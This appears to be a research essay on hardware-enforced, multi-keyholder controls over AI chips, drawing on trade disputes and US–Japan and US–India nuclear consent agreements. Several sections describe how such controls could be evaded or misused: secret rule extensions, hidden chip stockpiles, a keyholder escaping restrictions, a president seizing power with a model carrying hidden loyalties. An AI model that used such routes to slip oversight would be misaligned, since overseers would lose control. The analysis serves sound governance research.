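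Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but both sides backed down when he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff that it had linked to fentanyl.

China's security argument had some basis, because these magnets go into missiles and fighter jets. But China eased the controls when it got concessions on unrelated goods and tariffs, so in practice they worked as a hold-up. The United States had treated its own security controls the same way.

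Another dispute that autumn involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, citing serious governance failures and the danger that Europe would lose essential technology. A court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from US restrictions.

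China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company packaged about 70% of the chips it made in Europe. Honda had to stop production in Mexico because it lacked parts that often cost a few cents. China accused the Dutch of interfering in a private business. After the summit in South Korea, China began granting exemptions for civilian use, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order. The court's measures stayed in place, and the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company kept arguing over supplies.

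China's export ban was a hold-up, and it largely worked on the Dutch minister but not on the court. The minister had acted to protect the supply of chips, but within days the supply had fallen. People disagree about whether the original Dutch order was a justified security measure.

### The alleged kill switch

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia won permission to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed US experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, would have required a way to check a chip's location, but not a way to turn the chip off.

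Nvidia denied that its chips gave anybody remote access or control. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches and should never have them. Reber argued that a control the owner doesn't hold is a permanent weakness that hackers will eventually find. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s. The government had wanted a way to read messages encrypted with the chip, and researchers found flaws in its design. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use them.

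China published no technical evidence for its claim, but over the following weeks its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In October, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Both the existence of a kill switch and China's motive are disputed. Officials would have given the same advice whether they feared sabotage or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject kill switches, although that doesn't make Reber's argument wrong.

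Nvidia could not easily have proved that its chips had no hidden switch, because each contains tens of billions of transistors. Shared keys would partly avoid this problem, since everyone would know that the lock was there. But they would also confirm the buyer's fear, because China turned chips away on the mere suspicion that a foreigner could stop them, and a chip with foreign keys would openly give foreigners that ability. Dividing control among several keyholders answers part of Reber's objection, because no single outsider could misuse the lock unless the rule gave that outsider a veto. A flaw in the signature check could still let an attacker stop every chip at once.

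### Email accounts and European clouds

American companies provide about 70% of Europe's cloud services. In February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The administration argued that the Court had no authority over American or Israeli citizens because neither country is a member. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official put on the sanctions list.

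In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the Court, but said it had been in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements can both be true, since Khan could have lost his email while everyone else at the Court kept theirs. It remains unclear who switched off his account, and whether Microsoft had told the Court that it had to be switched off.

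The sanctions resemble a hold-up because they were meant to make the Court change course, but no public evidence shows that any American official asked for the email account to be closed. A company's caution about breaking the law may have been enough to cause the closure. By the end of 2025 the Court had not withdrawn the warrant and was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

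In July 2025, the EU placed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's state oil company, over Russia's war in Ukraine. Within days, the sanctions led Microsoft to suspend Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, complaining that it had paid for the services in full, and Microsoft restored them before the end of the month. The EU presumably saw the suspension as a side effect of a measure against Russia, and it asked Nayara for nothing in return.

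Developers of AI models can refuse service too. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a US Senate committee that in September 2025 the company had barred users in China and majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. He presented this as a duty to national security (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic asked those companies for no concession, so the ban was either a security measure or a freeze. It also kept the models from firms that compete with Anthropic. A developer can also refuse service by setting limits on its own government, as in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

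### How the targets looked for a way out

China has moved towards its own chips even when American ones were available. In late 2025 it told new state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips. Chinese technology companies also stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips before several rounds of US controls.

Developers without enough computing power are still at a serious disadvantage. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, cites reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, cut off long conversations for non-paying users in November to save scarce computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how far the compute installed in the United States will exceed the compute Chinese firms can use anywhere in the world.

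| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

On these estimates, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under strict controls and fast growth in Chinese production, the same as under lenient controls and slow growth. The future strength of the controls as leverage therefore depends heavily on how fast China expands production. Opponents of strict controls, including Huang, argue that tightening them speeds up China's move to self-reliance. They may be right, but China turned away from the H20 after the United States had loosened its policy. A supplier that has stopped deliveries once may not be able to win the buyer back by promising to resume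 them.

The United States responded similarly to the rare-earth controls. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In February 2026 the government announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion. For now, these measures mostly give the country time to build new refineries, which takes years.

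European governments have started by replacing American software, which is easier to replace than chips. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in 2025, and France plans to stop using American video-call services in its administration by 2027. Amazon opened a separate "sovereign" cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own European management. But Amazon still owns it and is still subject to American law. By Farrell and Newman's reasoning, leverage depends on who can give orders to the operator, and moving the servers to Germany does not determine that.

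American suppliers also lose from this. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) cites experts who said that Washington's ad hoc decisions about foreign access to advanced models were damaging its effort to sell American AI abroad, while cheap Chinese models were becoming a more serious alternative.

### Would a state accept a foreign key?

A government that has followed these disputes would have good reason to be wary of a key held by another country, even an ally. The H20 chip went from permitted to restricted and back in about three months, for reasons unrelated to how anyone was using it. A keyholder that now intends to use its veto only against coups may be tempted to use it in a tariff dispute three years from now.

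States with few alternatives might accept chips with foreign keys anyway. If Kazakhstan could get its 100,000 chips only on those terms, it would probably take them, because locked chips are worth more to it than none. China would probably refuse, as would any state that could make its own chips or had a stock of older ones without locks. A scheme that spread through chip sales alone would therefore bind dependent countries first and might never reach the ones with the most compute.

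Mutual keys, where two states each hold keys to the other's clusters, might be easier to accept. China and the United States each suspended controls in October 2025 partly because each could hurt the other, and states with mutual keys would be in a similar position. A state that blocked a harmless job could expect a refusal in return. That would discourage hold-ups, and also freezes if the retaliation hurt the keyholder more than the delay helped it.

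But fear of retaliation can also stop a state from refusing when it should. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers, had been under American investigation since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until November 23, 2026. Asked about the delay, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied with a list of steps they had taken since 2024. If Trump was right, the United States delayed enforcing its own security rules because China had leverage of its own. In the seven-key example, a president who already controlled four keys would need only one more and could seek it from an ally that depends on the host for weapons or chips.

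## What should happen to the chips when keyholders disagree?

A refusal gives a keyholder leverage only because of the fallback, which is what the chips do afterwards. In the earlier bargaining example, a fallback worth 80 out of 100 cut a veto holder's share from 50 to 10. The fallback can also determine which side has to give way, and sometimes that is the veto holder.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) describes Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, in which one side proposes a policy and the other accepts it or keeps the status quo. Suppose a host government proposes a limit on the size of training runs. An ally wants a limit of 10 and prefers limits closer to it. If a veto means no training at all, the ally will accept any limit up to 20, because 20 is no further from 10 than zero is. If a veto leaves an old limit of 8 in place, the ally will accept nothing above 12. A host that wants the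 highest possible limit therefore gets 20 when the fallback is harsh and only 12 when it is mild.

This ally is in a weak position because it wants some training to go ahead. A harsh fallback favours the side that minds it least, so an ally with no AI industry could accept a total ban for as long as it liked, and the host would have to make the concessions.

### Rules that expire

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the fullest plan for handling disagreements. The plan builds on the proposed FlexHEG processor, which would check each job against rules stored in its firmware, the software built into a device. One rule might forbid training above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test.

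Keyholders would sign the rules instead of each job. An ally with a grievance about steel could raise it only a few times a year instead of with every job, but its refusal could affect every chip at once.

In the basic version, the keyholders are major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. This prevents some states from writing rules that favour themselves. It also means the rules can never be stricter than the most risk-tolerant keyholder will accept, and each added keyholder may be more tolerant than the rest.

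Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer version by then. Without a deadline, an owner who disliked a new rule could never install it, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. Sending the chip an order to stop would not solve this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order.

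If the rules expired every three months and only a unanimous vote could renew them, any one keyholder could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller share of the keyholders, such as a majority, extend the current rules. Suppose three states hold keys and the current version of the rules expires on March 31. If all three sign a new version, owners install it. If one refuses, the other two can extend the old version to June 30. If two refuse to sign anything, every chip locks on April 1.

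The number of signatures needed for an extension can be set anywhere from one to three, with the same trade-off as any other threshold.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals that lock the chips | Smallest group that could extend the rules in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n votes change the rules, with some states holding several votes each. They write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block a change alone, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If 67 of 100 votes can pass a rule, a state with 33 votes can't block it, because the other 67 are enough. The state would need 34, so a government that accepted 33 votes thinking it had a veto would be mistaken.

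They expect major states to insist on a veto anyway. Without one, a large enough group could pass a rule slowing down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology.

### Two against one

If extending the rules takes two of three signatures, any two keyholders can threaten to let the rules expire unless the third makes a concession. Changing the rules still requires the third state's signature, but that state may sign under pressure.

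Aarne and Petrie do not work out how strong this threat would be. Its strength depends on who owns the chips, because the two states would lock their own chips too. Suppose the third state's chips are worth 100 to it over the period in dispute, and the other two states' chips are worth 20 in total. By the earlier formula, the pair can take half the difference between the two losses, or 40. If each state has chips worth 100, the pair would lose 200 to make the third state lose 100, so the threat is hardly believable. This coercion therefore works mainly for states with few chips against a state with many.

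Some people would welcome such leverage. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that a group of keyholders could use it to make the others share the benefits of AI fairly or accept higher safety standards. But the same threat would work equally well for a demand about tariffs.

### A secret extension

Letting any one keyholder extend the rules would stop two from ganging up on the third, but it would also make cheating easier. If all three states saw evidence that a certain kind of training is dangerous and signed stricter rules, one of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in a few of its own data centres. Nothing on those chips would reveal that stricter rules exist.

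Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension would force the cheat to find accomplices, but it would bring back the danger of hostage-taking. Chips could also send inspectors a signed report of the version they are running, and block any return to an earlier one. That works for chips the inspectors know about, but a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit and install them in a secret data centre.

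Another remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that in any such system, a signature proves that the keyholder signed something, but proving that the keyholder did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that contains the key, because a single hidden copy would be enough to cheat.

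Aarne and Petrie propose requiring a separate licence for each chip as a way to rebuild trust after chips have actually gone missing. A government could deny licences to the missing chips and prove to others that it had done so. It could also use this power to deny licences to companies it dislikes.

### A keyholder that has escaped the rules

The worst case in the plan starts when a keyholder discovers how to get around the restrictions on its own chips. It then loses nothing in a lockdown, so it can refuse to sign and let everyone else's chips stop, even if it first withheld its signature only as a bargaining tactic.

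The extension rule only partly solves this. If the remaining keyholders have enough signatures, they can keep their chips running, but only under the old rules. They can't loosen those rules to catch up, because changing them requires the signature of the state that escaped. Aarne and Petrie warn that the mere possibility of falling so far behind could lead important states to reject the whole arrangement.

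*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an update to the rules can also change who has to sign later updates. The other keyholders could therefore use an update to remove the escaped state, but under unanimity that state would have to approve its own removal. If a majority could remove a keyholder, it could also remove an honest one that was blocking a power grab.

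Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable to have chips report what they do without locking them, provided that reporting was enough to deal with the risks. They use a simple model of an AI race between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning the race is worth 1.5, while losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. They assume that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first then pays only if

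1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1

where p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe. It pays when p is above 74%. If the other state can respond by dropping its own restraint immediately, p should stay fairly close to 50%. If locks hold the other state back while it looks for a way around them, p could be much higher.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a state does better by breaking the agreement once p is above 56%. Chips that report without locking would do little against a president who already controls the data centres, because other states would learn about the coup but could not stop the chips.

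### If the chips lock

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a complete lock could work. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each keep an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is turned on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and every operation reduces it. When a circuit's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as addition or passing data, and the chip becomes useless.

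Switching chips off whenever keyholders disagree would be expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a shutdown ends the economic benefits of running existing models, which makes restraint much more costly. Hospitals and power stations may also come to depend on those models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that successful attacks on AI in essential services could cause serious harm, and a keyholder could cause similar harm by letting a chip's licence expire.

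Delay favours keyholders with few chips of their own and rivals with a stock of older chips without locks. It hurts the states that have done the most to build AI into daily life.

A lock also gives the strongest protection against a power grab, because it works even if the rules didn't foresee the usurper's plan. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip can't tell whether a user is looking for software weaknesses to repair them or to attack someone. If a president uses an approved model to attack opponents, the rules may allow every step, but keyholders who see what is happening can still refuse to renew.

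But the president can choose when to begin a coup, and one that starts the day after a three-month licence is renewed has three months of computing power. Owners might also save up licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that a stockpile would keep chips running after regulators had stopped issuing licences, and suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used up the old licences before issuing more. A stockpile would also protect an honest host from a hold-up, for the same length of time as it would supply a usurper.

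Shorter licences would give a usurper less time to use the chips, but they would also give keyholders more chances to make demands. A three-month licence must be renewed four times a year, and a weekly one 52 times. In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who devised the concept, suggests that chips should be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. If consent also had to be renewed that often, there would be more than 50,000 renewals a year. Nobody could bargain over each one, so keyholders would have to automate their signatures, and a keyholder would start a hold-up by switching the automation off.

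With very short licences, a broken network connection would also shut down the chips. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes licences that last for days, delivered by satellite link or courier if the network fails. It also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal or use to secretly sign licences.

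A president trying to seize power might even benefit from a lockdown. If foreign keyholders refused to sign and hospital systems failed, the president could blame them and use the emergency to justify removing the locks.

### If the old rules continue

When an extension keeps the old rules in force, existing services continue and a refusal does much less damage. A keyholder can still hold up anything that needs a new rule, such as a training run larger than the current limit allows.

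If the old rules stay in force during a deadlock, delay benefits whoever those rules suit. When new evidence shows that a common training method is dangerous, for example, a developer that relies on the method gains from every month of argument, and so does its government. The states that want a stricter rule may have to make concessions to get it. Under a lockdown, the side that wants to use the chips has to make concessions instead.

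This fallback is the most convenient one for a patient usurper. A president could wait until the rules were permissive enough and then block any change to them. If changes must be unanimous, one key is enough to block a stricter rule. If one signature is also enough for an extension, the president could do both alone, and all the chips would keep running even if every other keyholder objected.

Requiring a majority for an extension is safer, but in the seven-key example the four keyholders in the host country are a majority by themselves. A president who gained control of those four could extend the old rules every three months for years. Whoever can extend the rules can authorise everything those rules allow, so an extension needs as much protection as any other form of consent.

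### If limited work can go on

A third possibility is for the chips to fall back on a permanent set of simple rules, called a baseline, when the main rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because no keyholder could block the work it allows.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe two kinds of work that a baseline might permit. One is any job on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world. Blocking these jobs would achieve little, because malicious users could probably get that much computing power anyway. The other is a list of jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place. If the list included the most popular models, most chips that serve the public could run without a licence, and owners would need one only to develop new AI.

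*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted activities such as running models, but only in monitored facilities. Monitors could correct a mistake more easily than designers could change a baseline built into millions of chips. But monitors would need access to the facilities, and a president in the middle of a coup would probably expel them.

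A baseline can also limit speed. Ansari reports a design from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. If each chip normally managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, repeating GPT-4's training would take about 19 months. That would slow a usurper considerably, but a hospital service that needed the full cluster would fail almost as surely as under a complete lock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that a generous baseline leaves the main rules with little force, while a very strict one is hardly better than none.

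If the baseline lets the chips keep running ordinary services during a disagreement, delay stops only the owner's frontier work. That leaves a keyholder that wants money or a lower tariff with much less leverage, but a rival that wants to slow the owner's next training run still gains as much from delay as before, because the training run is still blocked.

Someone trying to seize power would look for whatever the baseline allows. If authorities signed a model as safe before anyone noticed its hidden loyalties, the chips would keep running it whatever the keyholders later decided. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that a model's dangers may not be discovered until long after its release. They also warn that states able to approve their own jobs in this way could undermine the international rules.

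Permanent approval protects owners, but it is also the main technical weakness, because keyholders can't force owners to install a correction if someone finds a flaw in the baseline. Letting approvals expire would solve that, but a keyholder could then demand something for each renewal again. Davidad proposes a similar permanence for sharing models. A country would run a shared model on its own chips, and the developer couldn't withdraw access or use the threat of withdrawal as leverage. The developer also couldn't stop the country from misusing the model, except through limits set in advance.

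Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the FlexHEG. If it worked, they think it could replace extensions, because the expiry of the main rules would be less disastrous. It might also persuade some states to accept majority voting on rule changes. But they doubt that a major state would tolerate indefinitely losing the right to do frontier research, however well its ordinary services ran.

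### Licences that any one state can issue

Another way to weaken each keyholder is to let the chips run on a licence from any one of several states. Aarne and Petrie point out that all of those states would then have to agree before anyone could disable an owner's chips. If the United States refused a licence over a trade dispute, the owner could get one from France or China.

This is a threshold of one, the opposite of unanimity, and it reverses the risks. With the seven independent keyholders from the earlier example, the chance that a legitimate use is blocked falls to 0.00001%, but a usurper has a 52% chance of capturing at least one keyholder, which is enough to authorise anything.

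The rule protects chip owners from foreign pressure but not from their own government, because a president whose own government issues licences wouldn't need to capture anyone. It could still be useful against thieves and terrorists, whom every state has a reason to refuse.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues apply the same idea to chips that work only in approved places. Such a chip would check its location by exchanging signals with trusted computers nearby. If only one state ran those computers, it could disable chips by blocking the replies, so the designers suggest letting chips rely on computers run by several states.

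### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet that lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to drop the expiry date and let owners choose whether to install an update. Owners would install only updates that gave them new freedoms, and no keyholder could take anything away by refusing to sign.

A keyholder could still demand concessions in return for granting a new permission. But like a chip supplier, it could threaten only future gains, not the cluster already running.

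A ratchet that began with permissive rules would be nearly useless, because nobody could respond to a new danger or fix a security flaw without the owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet working if its first rules were very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all jobs above a moderate size and then allow particular kinds as they learned more. Most of the world's chips would not have the new locks at first, so the chips that did might start in data centres that only ran approved models.

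Such a scheme would become less safe over time. As algorithms improved, jobs below the original size limit could become dangerous, and keyholders could not lower the limit. Exceptions would also be permanent, so a government that planned to misuse its chips could behave well until it had obtained a broad one.

A more ambitious solution is to limit what future rules may contain. Davidad wants keyholders to be able to give up some powers irreversibly, so that they can promise never to restrict certain kinds of computing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider this infeasible for at least the first versions. Engineers would have to define terms like "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one in any future rule, and enforce the definition with firmware that nobody could ever correct. To ban hold-ups, they would also have to define when a rule unfairly disadvantages one state,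 which would be harder still.

### The case for embracing the veto

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that no remedy may be necessary. If advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, they suggest, it could be reasonable to require every major stakeholder's consent before anyone develops it further. On this view, a single keyholder's power to stop AI development worldwide is a strength of the system. They present this as an option without committing to it.

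The veto would also help states that are falling behind. A state that expects a rival's AI to make it defenceless may be tempted to attack while it still can, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. If it could stop the rival's chips instead, it could negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use such vetoes regularly. They call the arrangement a less explosive version of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

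The argument is fairly strong if it is right about the size of the danger. By the earlier calculation for independent keyholders, requiring all seven signatures makes sense only if a disaster would do at least tens of thousands of times as much harm as blocking a legitimate use. A training run that might kill everyone could plausibly meet that standard.

It is a weaker argument for giving the veto to a few governments. A state's signature shows that its leaders consent, perhaps in return for fighter jets, but it is little evidence of whether the people exposed to the risk do. Keyholders may also use the veto for reasons other than those that justified it. A state might block a training run because it fears the model, or because it wants two more years for its own companies to catch up. Each keyholder also gains more from evading the veto the more fully the others obey it.

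Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be most workable if chips for AI research were separate from chips that run finished models. The veto would apply only to the research chips, and a baseline rule would prevent the others from being used for research. Hospitals could then keep using their existing systems during a dispute. The separation would do less to prevent a coup, because a president who already had a loyal model could run it on the chips the veto didn't cover.

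## Which uses of compute should need consent each time?

Each request for consent gives keyholders a new chance to bargain, so requiring consent less often should lead to fewer hold-ups. But it also gives them fewer chances to stop something dangerous.

When there are many requests, a keyholder can wait for the one the host needs most urgently. It also gets practice, and the veto holders in the Nottingham experiment took more in their later games. The host has also usually spent its money by the time requests begin, which raised a veto holder's take from 20 to 50 in the earlier bargaining example.

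But when requests are rare, each one matters more. A keyholder who consents for thirty years at once may demand more in return, and a mistake could last the whole time.

### Four places to put the key

Founders could require consent for every workload, for large training runs, for copying a model's weights, or for changing the rules that chips enforce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. Founders might control copying by encrypting the weights, so that a new data centre could load the model only after enough keyholders had signed.

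The table assumes a five-of-seven rule and a 10% chance that each keyholder independently refuses a given request. The numbers of requests are invented but plausible for a large host.

| Consent needed for | Requests a year | Chance of at least one block | What it can stop in a power grab | What a freeze can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each workload | 10,000 | Almost certain (about 257 blocks) | Any step that keyholders recognise | Everything, including hospital services |
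| Each large training run | 4 | 10% | Building a powerful new model | The host's next model |
| Each copy of weights to a new site | 12 | 27% | Moving a model to a data centre the plotters control | Back-up sites and sharing with allies |
| Each change of rules | 2 | 5% | Loosening the rules in advance | New kinds of use, and stricter safety rules |

If each workload needed a key, keyholders would have to review 27 jobs a day. They would soon automate their approvals, which would remove most of the protection that makes this option look safest. Any group able to refuse one job could still shut down the whole cluster by refusing every job. With the other three keys, services already running continue during a dispute.

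Those three keys also leave gaps. A president who wants a model with hidden loyalties could retrain an existing one, which takes far less compute than building one and might fall below the size limit. A key over weights doesn't stop the plotters from using a model where it already is.

### Tokai and permission by the tonne

Nuclear suppliers have faced the same choice for decades. When the United States sells reactor fuel abroad, it usually keeps the right to approve or refuse reprocessing, which separates plutonium from the used fuel. Plutonium can fuel some reactors, but it can also be used in bombs.

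Under a 1968 pact, Japan needed American agreement to reprocess US-supplied fuel. Japan had invested more than $200 million in a reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, and was about to start it when Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 (Costello, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2003). Carter opposed the spread of reprocessing. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, called the plant a matter of life and death for a country that depended on imported oil. *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a 1980 State Department briefing paper, acknowledges that American officials had urged Japan to build the plant in the late 1960s.

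Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) advised in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that the United States' right concerned only whether safeguards, the inspections that detect diverted plutonium, would work at Tokai. They still wanted Japan to put off a second, larger plant and to say publicly that using plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature. They estimated that the more plausible technical changes would cost Japan between $15 million and $400 million.

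In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess 99 tonnes. In return, Japan accepted largely American terms on several other nuclear issues. The two governments later extended the deal to April 1981, with a statement that Japan was unlikely to buy land for the second plant before then. By November 1980 the plant had used 79 of its 99 tonnes, and Japan wanted to start on another 50 to 70 in January. State Department officials were considering a second 99 tonnes, which would postpone the next "crunch point" by about a year.

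Unlike Turkey's demand for fighter jets, these demands all concerned plutonium, and the danger was real. The dispute otherwise closely resembles a hold-up, because Japan had already paid for the plant and each new allowance let the United States ask for things its original right did not cover. According to Costello, the United States had no say over fuel from a British-supplied reactor at Tokai, and American arms-control officials calculated that this fuel could provide enough plutonium for Japan's next experimental reactor. That fuel was the equivalent of a few unlocked chips.

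### Consent in advance

A new nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States took effect in July 1988. It replaced the old restrictions with "blanket consent", according to the Associated Press's *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987). The main treaty, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* and Japan (1987), still allows reprocessing only "if the parties agree", but it obliges them to arrange this on a long-term, predictable basis.

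A companion agreement, reprinted by GAO (1988), the auditing office of the US Congress, gives consent to reprocessing at listed plants for as long as the main treaty lasts. Japan can add a plant by sending a notice confirming, among other things, that it has agreed safeguards with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The United States must reply within 30 days, and its reply may only acknowledge receipt.

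Either government can suspend its consent if exceptional events, such as a serious breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would otherwise significantly raise the danger that nuclear weapons will spread or the threat to its own security. The clause reserves suspension for "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern" and requires prior consultation and a decision at the highest levels of government. A suspension must go no further and last no longer than necessary.

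GAO thought this gave up too much control. Instead of judging each request before Japan could act on it, officials would have to monitor what Japan did and suspend consent in an extreme case. US law required them to give most weight to "timely warning", which meant learning of a diversion well before the other country could make a bomb. GAO argued that nobody could promise such warning for thirty years while technology, inspection methods and political relations changed. It preferred to write the conditions into the agreement but still have officials approve each request, on a faster timetable.

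The agreement went ahead, and neither side asked to review it when its first thirty years ended in 2018, according to The Japan Times (2018). This suggests that advance consent can last between close allies, but not that it would work between rivals. The agreement also allowed plutonium, a dangerous material, to build up, and by 2018 Japan was looking for ways to reduce its stockpile.

Since 2018 either government has been able to end the treaty on six months' notice. Article 5, which makes reprocessing depend on mutual agreement, would survive, but the advance consent would not. The United States could therefore regain much of its old leverage by giving notice. Founders of a compute scheme would need to ensure that ending the advance consent also ended the chips' signature requirement, or that neither could end easily.

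India later obtained similar terms. According to Carnegie Endowment (2010), a 1982 US policy had limited long-term consent of this kind to the European Union and Japan. The United States agreed in 2008 to extend it to India, but a dispute over the grounds for suspension helped delay the detailed arrangements until 2010.

The 2010 text comes close to explicitly banning hold-ups and freezes. Neither government may use national security as a pretext for "securing commercial advantage" or for "delaying, hampering or hindering" the other's peaceful nuclear activities. A suspension lasts no more than three months unless the government that imposed it gives specific written reasons for an extension. After six months, the two governments must discuss compensation.

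Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, argues that these assurances have little value, because the United States decides for itself whether its security is at risk and promises only to talk about compensation. Chellaney also complains that India lacks the arbitration clause that Japan has, although Japan's applies only if both governments agree to use it. The criticism is largely right, but the agreement's text makes a hold-up more awkward, because a government whose real aim is a lower tariff would have to put a different reason in writing and stand by it at the highest level.

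### When supplies stop anyway

Consent to use fuel doesn't help a country that can't get any. In 1963 the United States promised to supply enriched uranium to a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for thirty years, and India promised to use no other enriched uranium there. P. V. Narasimha Rao, then foreign minister, told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, what happened next (*Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981).

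India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and American deliveries began to slip the following year. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and the United States applied it to the 1963 agreement. Carter overruled the US nuclear regulator in 1980 to approve two shipments, but only one had arrived by April 1981. By then American negotiators were suggesting that the two countries end the agreement.

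In July 1982 the United States proposed France as a substitute supplier. Rao explained in *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that France first accepted the 1963 terms, then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. The United States had wanted the same condition. When France stopped supplying the fuel in 1993, some Indian officials saw it as pressure to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

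The United States had a serious security reason to change its policy, because India had tested a nuclear explosive. But the station's fuel supply came to depend on a law that did not exist when India made the deal. A second supplier helped only partly, because it shared the United States' concerns. A compute host that can choose between keyholders would have the same problem if all of them wanted the same concession.

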